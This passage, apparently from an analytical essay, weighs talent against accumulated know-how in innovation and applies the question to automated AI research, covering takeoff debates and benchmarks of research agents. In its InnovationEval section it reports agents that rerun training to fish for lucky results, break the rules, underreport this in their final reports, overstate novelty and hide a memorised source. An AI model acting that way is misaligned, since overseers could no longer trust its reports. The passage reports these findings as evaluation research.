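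When Patel asked whether genes could explain the pattern, Henrich replied that the fields are narrow enough to separate natural from synthetic adhesives, and that there are surely no genes for preferring one to the other. This is a good argument against a genetic explanation of which field people choose, but it does not explain why they invent at all. Children of inventors could inherit general ability and apply it to whatever their parents talk about. The families who moved are better evidence that exposure also creates inventors.

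None of these studies measures how fast a technology improves. If a child who would have become an inventor becomes a lawyer instead, someone else may make the same invention a year later. The evidence that ability and exposure affect who invents is therefore stronger than the evidence that either one limits how much is invented.

### Taking away one input

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined how the deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists who were still active affected their co-authors. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. It fell more for those who worked on similar topics, but no more for those who had worked near the scientist who died. The co-authors had apparently lost a source of ideas that neither the scientist's papers nor other colleagues could fully replace.

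Ordinary inventors are also hard for their partners to replace. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, found that when an inventor died early, the co-inventors' patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower eight years later. The partners had presumably built up know-how that was useful mainly for working with each other.

However, a star scientist's death does not necessarily harm the field, even if it harms the star's colleagues. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined 452 such deaths. Former collaborators published less in the dead scientist's area, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge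 a living leader. As in the virus game, a dominant approach can hold back alternatives, so the most able person in a field may advance it while also narrowing the range of approaches that others pursue.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares physics, chemistry and mathematics departments that lost many scientists or buildings with those that lost few. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical difference between a department and the average). Losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing within about 15 years, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, partly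 because they could no longer attract equally good replacements.

The dismissed scientists took both their ability and their know-how with them, so Waldinger's comparison cannot show which of the two mattered more. It also does not show that equipment is unimportant in AI research, because AI researchers need chips to test anything large, whereas a mathematician in 1945 could work in a borrowed room.

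Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields rose by 31%. The émigrés had this effect mainly by drawing new people into those fields, and hardly changed the output of inventors already there. This fits the case studies in which know-how travelled with people, which may also happen when AI companies hire one another's staff.

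The First World War came closer to removing knowledge while leaving researchers in place, because it cut scientists off from journals and colleagues on the other side. After the war, Allied scientists excluded Germans and Austrians from international conferences and organisations until the mid-1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the latest research from abroad with those who had relied on research from their own country. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

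The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most output in absolute terms, so talent did not protect them. This is some of the best evidence that progress depends on accumulated know-how, because output fell although the scientists were as able as before. But the separation also deprived them of collaborators, visits and rivals, and the study cannot show how much of the loss came from papers they had not read.

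Losing scientists and losing access to knowledge both seem to have reduced output, as we would expect if ability and accumulated knowledge each make the other more productive. But adding more of either would not necessarily help as much as losing it hurt.

### The burden of knowledge

A growing stock of knowledge can also be an obstacle, which Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). People have to learn what others already know before they can improve on it. As the amount to learn grows, they must either study longer or master a narrower part of the field. Those who specialize need more colleagues to cover the rest.

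Jones found that in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones estimated that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began productive work at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end.

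These trends could have other causes, such as longer compulsory training or expensive equipment that people have to share. But two episodes support Jones's explanation. When quantum mechanics made much of the older physics less useful in the 1920s, physicists began doing their prize-winning work at younger ages, and the age later rose again. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its mathematicians' work became much more accessible in the West. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that mathematicians then began to collaborate more, particularly in the areas where Soviet work had been strongest.

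The burden may not apply to a machine that has read the literature. Patel suggested to Henrich that an AI could get the equivalent of a doctorate in every field and share the benefit among all its copies. A developer only has to train the model once, whereas every human generation has to start again. If people work until 65, starting at 23 instead of 31 gives them 42 productive years instead of 34, an increase of about 24%. Combining several specialities in one mind could help much more, since a machine could match a problem in one field with a solution from another without specialists having to confer.

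A machine would escape less of the burden of learning existing knowledge if the literature leaves out what it needs. It would still have to acquire unwritten laboratory know-how and companies' unpublished results, and keep up with research published after its training. It might also fail to recall a paper from its training when that paper is relevant. Even someone who knew everything already discovered might need more experiments per discovery than researchers needed in the past, which economists discuss as ideas getting harder to find.

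The burden may also be lighter in AI research than in older sciences. Patel pointed out that people in their twenties make many of the big innovations in Silicon Valley, before they could have accumulated decades of know-how. Henrich answered that growing up there had taught them where to direct their efforts. If beginners need only a few years to reach the frontier, a machine that skips those years gains less than it would in a field like medicine.

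### Discoveries that several people make

People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will make the discovery.

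Henrich applied this argument to Einstein in the conversation with Patel. Before publishing special relativity in 1905, Einstein had read about many of the ideas behind it with a small group of friends. His job at the patent office involved devices for synchronising distant clocks. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré reached the same equations at almost the same time, though he interpreted them less radically. Patel objected that Einstein published several other major discoveries in the same year, which is hard to explain by his reading group. Henrich agreed that Einstein was special, but noted that Einstein then spent decades mistakenly opposing quantum mechanics.

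The sociologist Robert Merton thought that genius and simultaneous discovery were compatible. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he gave the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 discoveries with others. About 30 other scientists made these discoveries between them, and several, including Helmholtz and Poincaré, were among the greatest of their time. On this view, no single discovery needed Kelvin, but he did the work of many people. The example also supports the reply that simultaneous discovery shows only that more than one able person was available. Nobody has shown that physicists less able than Poincaré would have found relativity by 1905, or even by 1925.

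Simultaneous discoveries can also happen by chance. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Several men would reach for some of the apples, and nobody would reach for others. He compared the numbers expected by chance with a list of 264 simultaneous discoveries that Merton had studied.

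| People reaching for the same apple | Expected apples | Discoveries on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Price's model closely matches Merton's list, although Price chose the number of possible discoveries to fit the data, and the list has more discoveries with six or more discoverers than chance would produce. Some ideas are probably nearly inevitable. But in the model over a third of possible discoveries are never made, so many simultaneous discoveries do not show that every discovery comes as soon as the knowledge for it exists.

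The model also gives a rough idea of what more researchers could do with a fixed stock of possible discoveries. Doubling the number of men to 2,000 would raise the number of apples picked from 632 to about 865, or 37%. Ten thousand men would pick nearly all the apples, but that is only 58% more than 1,000 men would pick. Progress would then depend on how quickly new apples grow. In research, discoveries make further discoveries possible, so a larger workforce would also help to create new opportunities. How quickly it could do so depends partly on how long the necessary experiments take.

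## Whether the human pattern carries over to AI researchers

All of this evidence comes from people, who learn slowly, forget, and die. Software lacks some of these limits, so what holds for weavers and physicists may not hold for automated researchers. Forecasters have argued about this for years, mostly by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

### What the rise of humans implies about AI

A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design. Yet humans took over the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards. Some forecasters infer that a modest change to a mind can enormously increase its abilities. They expect a similar jump in AI, which they call a fast takeoff.

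The objection from cultural evolution is that individual minds never made such a jump. Small children do not do much better than chimpanzees on tests of memory or simple physics, but they are far better at learning by imitation. On this view, our ancestors became powerful because they began to keep what earlier generations had learned, and this knowledge then took tens of thousands of years to build up. Developers already train language models on much of it. The models can't begin learning from culture a second time, so the human case gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI.

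*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the supply of data from trial and error limits every kind of intelligence. It discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed in days what people had learned about the board game Go over centuries. The program could generate unlimited data by playing against itself, which isn't possible in the physical world. The essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

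AI research lies between Go and the physical world. Its experiments run on computers, and many take minutes or hours, though the largest take months. The supply of data therefore depends mainly on compute, which makes the Go example less reassuring than the essay suggests. According to the essay, large numbers of copied agents will build up a culture of their own, though not suddenly.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected gradual progress for a different reason. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology or culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should find such changes one at a time. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, doubts this. Culture may be nearly useless until a species copies accurately, after which small gains in accuracy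 matter a great deal. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill is lost after ten learners on average, compared with 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%.

Developers can also overlook simple improvements. For example, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, after an influential book criticised them. Ngo gave only about a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to AI, but still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and pointed out that the "gradual" progress Christiano predicts is already much faster than most people expect.

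Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* puts numbers on the cultural explanation. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, and doubts that OpenAI's preparatory experiments for GPT-4 used even as much compute as the final training run.

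Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that Pope underestimated the compute used for experiments. But a factor of ten is far less than 100,000, so the conclusion still holds. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* raises the more basic objection that our ancestors may already have had other ways of passing on what they learned. If so, something else could have made learning more valuable, and culture would be only part of the explanation.

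Pope allows that AI systems could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or collecting their own training data, though Pope expects a smaller jump than the one humans got from culture. The argument therefore rebuts one poor reason for expecting an intelligence explosion but has little bearing on automated researchers.

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, draws the opposite lesson from human history. Humans invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design that hadn't evolved for any of them. Children who grow up without a grammatical language to imitate can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. Once a system with this core does anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of work, over at most about two years, to take it far beyond human ability.

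Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize, as an example of how a simple idea can stay hidden. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, but that isn't evidence of whether a simple core of intelligence exists. The human brain shows that one compact design can eventually produce all of modern technology. But that took billions of brains and many thousands of years, so Byrnes's short timetable depends on machines learning and sharing knowledge much faster than people do. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids, rather like search engines, which is hard to reconcile with what AI agents did in mathematics in 2026.

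AI need not follow the human pattern, whichever account of human history is right. Human culture grows slowly partly because people sleep, age, talk slowly and have to teach every child from the beginning. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, the penalty for a larger brain also grew faster than the brain itself, whereas the cost of running an AI model rises roughly in proportion to its size. An AI system might therefore need less culture than we did, or get far more out of it than we can.

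### What copying changes

In their 2025 conversation, Patel suggested to Henrich that AI fits Henrich's theory better than people do. If a collective brain depends on how many minds it contains and how well they are connected, billions of AI systems that copy knowledge directly should outdo any human society. Humans would seem as isolated as the Tasmanians to an AI that could consult the whole internet at once. Patel applied the same idea to companies. Nobody knows exactly what makes a firm like SpaceX effective, and firms often lose that effectiveness as people leave. If all the staff were AIs, the owner could save the entire firm at its best and set a thousand copies to work on other hardware problems.

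Henrich thought this was possible but worried that perfect copying would remove some sources of innovation. Many innovations began as copying mistakes, and others came from chance meetings. Henrich pointed to research that tracked mobile phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Shocks such as wars and pandemics also force societies to change and bring in new information. A firm that worked perfectly when its owner saved a copy might not suit the world ten years later. Henrich suggested keeping many different versions of the firm, which would solve at least the last problem.

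Patel's answer on mistakes was that language models already make plenty of them, and that inventing a false fact is not so different from being creative. This answer is incomplete. Mistakes in copying helped human groups because people could see that a few of the results were better and copied those. A machine can easily make random errors, but it also needs a quick way to find the good ones. Of Henrich's worries, the one about shocks seems the least serious for AI research, because new chips and rivals' models keep upsetting established methods.

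Machines can also read almost the whole written record, which largely frees them from the burden of knowledge that Jones described. *Limits to Learning* expresses doubt that this helps much, because a person can get most of what is useful in a hundred papers by skimming them and reading the best. That may be true within one speciality, but it is less convincing across specialities, where people don't know which hundred papers to skim.

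### Henrich's formula with perfect copies

In Henrich's formula, average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*) per generation, where α is the typical loss in copying, β is the spread of results, and *N* is the number of learners. Henrich did not design the formula for software, so it serves here only as an illustration.

For exact copies, α is zero, so even a single learner loses nothing on average. There is then no critical population size, and AI systems could not lose a craft as small human groups may have done. But if every copy also makes exactly the same attempt, β is zero too, and so is the whole expression, which means that even a million copies would preserve a skill without ever improving it.

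Suppose instead that copying is perfect but the learners' attempts still differ. A thousand learners would gain about 7.5β per generation and a million about 14.4β, an increase of 6.9β. If skill follows a normal curve with the same overall spread, the increase is only about 2.1β. Variety among learners can easily matter more than their number. If the million learners were so alike that β fell by half, they would gain about 7.2 times the original β, slightly less than the thousand more varied learners.

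Shortening each generation speeds up progress more than adding learners does. Going from a thousand learners to a million slightly less than doubles the gain per generation, while halving the length of a generation doubles the gain per year. One AI agent can brief another in seconds, but in the formula a generation ends only when learners can tell whose result was best. If that takes a three-month training run, a generation lasts at least three months, however fast the agents think.

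Copies of a language model differ in practice, because models choose their words partly at random and developers can give them different instructions. But the copies share their training, and therefore many of their assumptions. *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a research problem with a shared forum. Anthropic gave each copy a slightly different starting point so that they would not all pursue nearly identical ideas. It told one to use tools for examining a model's inner workings, for example, and another to consider giving some training data more weight. This took almost no effort, but people had to think of it and provide the different starting points.

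### What agents lose when they leave notes

A trained model can be copied exactly, but what an agent learns while working on a task usually isn't part of the model. The agent has to pass it on some other way, often as a short written summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much gets lost.

Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and one button starts a countdown that ends the game unless the player completes the operation correctly. An agent with no information almost never wins in one attempt, but one given a 300-character statement of the rules wins almost every time. The layout changes with each attempt, so memorising the winning moves doesn't help.

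An experiment with six models compared a single agent, which made eight attempts at each game and remembered all of them, with a chain of eight agents, which made one attempt each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent had on an even earlier attempt. The two strongest models lost 19% and 26% of what they could have learned, and the others lost between 30% and 48%.

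To find the cause, Liu varied what the agents received. The table shows the results for one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost most. Scores are out of five, averaged over the last four attempts.

| What each agent had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all earlier attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
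| Its own memory of all earlier attempts | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as its successor could read everything. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Some rules become visible only when you compare several attempts, and an agent that has seen only one doesn't know which of its observations will matter later. It leaves out ones that will, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. Telling agents to record evidence or list open questions hardly helped. Making the notes five times as long helped a lot, probably because they then had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

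This resembles the case of Fogbank, whose original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered. Machines have an advantage because an agent, unlike a chemist, can keep a complete log of its work. A laboratory that saved every log could avoid much of the loss that Henrich called α. However, Liu's full record covered at most seven short games. The logs of a large research project could be far too long for an agent to read in one go, in which case someone would have to summarise them.

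Liu compared the result with an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of people passed on messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. The games were different and the human players could pass on a route that still worked, so the comparison might not mean that people write better notes. The loss also occurred with stronger models. It was small on games that weaker models found hard but larger on games that the stronger models could only just work out, and research consists largely of problems of this second kind.

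### Societies of agents

Liu's chains had only one learner per generation. Evans and colleagues expect the next large advance to come from many agents working together, though their main evidence is about single models. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long line of thought before they answer, often produce something like an argument among several people, in which one voice proposes, another objects, and a third checks. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose. Models rewarded only for correct answers began to do this more, even though developers had not trained them to.

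Evans and colleagues conclude that good reasoning is social even inside one mind. They recommend that developers borrow from research on human organisations, which has studied team size, hierarchy and conflict for a century. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy a part, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. Stable roles would matter more than who fills them, just as a judge's role in court stays the same whoever holds it.

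The finding about reasoning models could equally support the ability picture. If one model can simulate a useful debate, it can do alone something that used to require a group. The simulated voices also share one set of parameters, so none has information that the others lack, whereas two scientists from different laboratories each know things the other doesn't. The wider claim, that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, is a historical analogy. It doesn't provide an estimate of how fast a society of agents would improve, or how much of the improvement would come from organisation rather than from better models.

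Experiments with artificial societies give some support to the idea that organisation matters. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulated a population of language-model agents and found that they could develop cumulative culture, with institutions, norms and objects that other agents reused. This happened only when the agents faced pressure from their environment, had limited mental capacity and could share what they made. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing. Limits on the agents helped, perhaps because an agent that can do everything alone has little reason to build on others' work. But building institutions in a simulated world is very different from improving a technology.

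Accumulated skills also need a user who can apply them. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a road traffic simulator and build a library of reusable skills, then tested three language models on new tasks. The library did not help every model, and it did not always make the work cheaper. Earlier work that Liu cites found another problem, which is that a text retold by a chain of language models tends to drift towards certain stable versions. Theories of such chains predict that learners who see only their predecessor's output will gradually replace evidence with what they already expected. Copies of one model share those expectations, so the change would probably go unnoticed within the chain.

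### Mathematics as a test without experiments

If slow experiments and unwritten know-how hold back AI research, then capable AI systems should progress much faster in mathematics than in AI research, because neither matters as much there. Mathematicians don't have to wait for training runs or master delicate lab techniques. Most of what they know is in print, and a computer can check a finished proof if someone writes it in a formal language.

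On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which equals about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. The proof may not have needed all 10,000 agents. One of them may have had the decisive idea while thousands explored dead ends, which is also how extra learners help in Henrich's formula.

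The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much the agents owed to unpublished human work. Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says that his prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. They produced it with a great deal of help from AI.

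If Buckmaster is right, the agents had the kind of help that British laboratories got from visiting a working laser. Even a one-sentence hint about which method is promising can save years. If OpenAI is right, its agents found the method from the published literature alone. The case can't show that machines no longer need human know-how until someone establishes which account is true.

The overall pace of results matters more than a single disputed proof. AI also helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems, in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis that djbinder posted on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and about 16 times the rate of the best earlier year, when mathematicians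 resolved four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general theorems, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This is strong evidence that a shortage of able minds had been the bottleneck on many of these problems. Mathematicians had worked on them for years with much the same literature, and progress sped up when more capable AI systems arrived in large numbers. The systems needed the centuries of human mathematics in their training, but that knowledge was already available, so a lack of it was not the bottleneck. It is less clear which ability made the difference. The new systems may reason better than mathematicians, or they may just be the first with enough knowledge of every branch of mathematics to combine results that no one person had read.

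The burst also fits the stock picture, since many new solvers arrived when problems had been piling up for decades, like new pickers at a tree with plenty of apples left in Price's orchard. A better test will come when the backlog runs low and mathematicians, human or artificial, have to come up with new theories and questions. People had chosen the famous problems and established that they were worth solving, so the count is weak evidence about research taste.

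Where AI research depends on large experiments, it will probably speed up less than mathematics did. A proof checker can reject a mistaken proof in minutes, so an agent can try again the same day. But an agent might need three months to find out that its idea for training a very large model was wrong. Its million copies would have to wait just as long, unless they could find a smaller experiment that gave the same answer.

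## Tests of AI agents on machine-learning research

Before agents can improve on earlier AI research, they usually have to get it working, and published papers leave out much of what that takes. Several recent tests measure how well agents can reproduce research, rediscover a method, write a paper or plan experiments. These tests can separate the effects of ability and know-how better than the historical evidence can, because testers can vary the model and the information it gets independently.

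### Filling the gaps in a paper

*What Papers Don't Tell You* uses Collins's three labels for tacit knowledge to classify the places where an agent can find what a paper leaves out. An agent gets relational knowledge from the cited papers and their code, somatic knowledge (for Collins, physical skill) from running the program, and collective knowledge from comparing many related papers.

The study's system, PaperRepro, has a step for each kind. It first ranks the cited papers by how useful their code is likely to be. Then, for each component of the target method, it decides whether to reuse existing code, adapt it or write new code. In recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the code in the first version came from earlier papers. Next, PaperRepro runs the program, compares the results with the published ones and repairs the code, repeating this many times if necessary.

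Finally, it consults notes on what usually works in that area. An agent had written these notes by reproducing groups of similar papers and recording the practices that appeared in about half or more of the papers in a group. It kept only the practices that improved results on other papers. In one area, the agent's first pass through the papers produced simple engineering rules, the second added tricks for training models, and the third added broader lessons, such as when a simpler design is enough.

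The researchers tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured the performance gap between the agent's code and the authors' own code, as a percentage of whichever performed better. Code that didn't run counted as a gap of 100%. Every system they compared used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The average gap was about 80% and 66% for two general-purpose coding agents, about 35% for the best earlier system for reproducing papers, and 10% for PaperRepro.

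The next table shows the gaps when the researchers removed the step for one kind of tacit knowledge.

| Version of PaperRepro | Recommendation systems | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without the analysis of related code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the notes on common practice | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without running and repairing the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Since the model stayed the same, much of the other systems' apparent lack of skill was probably a lack of information. The most valuable information came from running the program, which an agent can do itself. PaperRepro's extra steps also gave it more computing and more chances to correct mistakes, so know-how may not explain the whole improvement.

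The notes also helped four other models, and even notes written by a smaller model improved the work of larger ones. So at least some of this know-how can pass from one AI system to another as text. But the agent had an important advantage over one doing original research, because it was reproducing a paper and knew roughly what score a correct program should get. It could therefore tell that something was wrong and keep making repairs.

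PaperBench, an earlier test by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), asked agents to reproduce 20 AI papers from scratch. The best agent at the time scored 21%. Agents are now far better at reproducing published research than they were two years ago, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

### Rediscovering a published method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a new method themselves. In this test, called InnovationEval, the agents had to improve post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Owen and Bye compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

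GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 3,000 hours.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. However, it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from practices outside the rules. When Owen and Bye excluded that part and compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

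Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in this test, the result may understate the model's ability.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also made the methods seem newer and more useful than they were. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check every result, and the checking would use up some of the time the agents saved.

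SDPO is a demanding standard because it worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that human researchers try don't. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The test shows that these agents could not produce a good new method on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher.

### When the agent already had the answer

By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models had come out that were probably trained on the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised the paper's details, so Owen and Bye expected the task to be easier for them.

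GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the published result.

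The runs with memorised knowledge are an imperfect test of whether agents can carry out a known idea. The instructions asked for a new technique, so copying SDPO faithfully would have disobeyed them. This may be why Astra reconstructed only part of it and did not disclose the source. An agent may also remember a paper's main idea but not every setting. In one run Fable 5 had the full text and did not have to rely on memory, but Anthropic's limits may still have affected the result.

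Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. This might be so for at least two reasons.

One possibility is that the paper leaves out something essential, as the articles about the TEA laser did. PaperRepro filled such gaps by trial and error, but its tasks involved recommendation systems and similar problems. Trial and error is much more expensive when post-training language models, so an agent with a fixed budget can make fewer attempts.

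The other possible reason is poor judgement. Someone who knows that a method has worked elsewhere should suspect their own code when the method fails for them. The Glasgow physicists kept trying to repeat the Russian measurement partly because they had come to trust the people who reported it. Fable 5.1 had similar reason to persist with SDPO, but it stopped because of a few bad results.

Whichever reason is right, knowing the winning idea helped the agents less than one might expect. If human engineers have similar trouble, a company that learns of a rival's method from a paper or a rumour will still have a lot of work to do before it can use the method.

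### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions with no score to maximise. They took the questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in incoming data that would make a certain kind of model less accurate, without raising false alarms about harmless changes.

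For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It could spend up to $3,000 on running costs, rent chips for experiments and had unrestricted internet access. The human authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction before the test had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The human authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and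 the other 1.

The agents abandoned good ideas on very little evidence. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The one working on data changes tested six approaches on small or artificial data sets and dropped them all within 14 hours, although more than 100 hours remained. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

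The agents did not make good use of criticism either. A separate AI reviewer read their drafts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, though it listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better experiments or a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

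Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had been encouraged to spend it. Kirgis and colleagues think that agents have learned from human writing how long work takes people, and do not realise how much more they can do in an hour. For example, an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software around the model had caused the poor result. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and starting to test its best idea on a larger scale only when most of the money was gone. It found a realistic data set, which the earlier agent had mostly worked without, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new.

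Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, used language models to label what an agent was doing at each stage of one of the shadow evaluations. The agent generated almost 13 million tokens, mostly through assistants it had delegated work to. The researchers found a lot of practical work and writing, but little sign that the agent spent a sustained period developing hypotheses.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their test. It covers only two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way, with far more computing power than the agents had. The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that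 runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the test.

The agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the papers, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. The project's members disagree about whether the cause was the agents' lack of creativity, poor judgement or inability to let go of an early conclusion.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used a much larger sample, 152 papers that another leading conference, ICLR, had selected for talks. Agents given comparable background information often failed to reach the human researchers' key decisions. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the rejections, because an agent can make a different decision that is just as good.

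### Planning experiments with less compute than experts

Agents do much better on *TasteVal*, which tests a narrower part of research. Its eight tasks measure how well a researcher designs experiments to investigate a problem and learns from them. The developers keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training, but they have published an example that isn't in the test.

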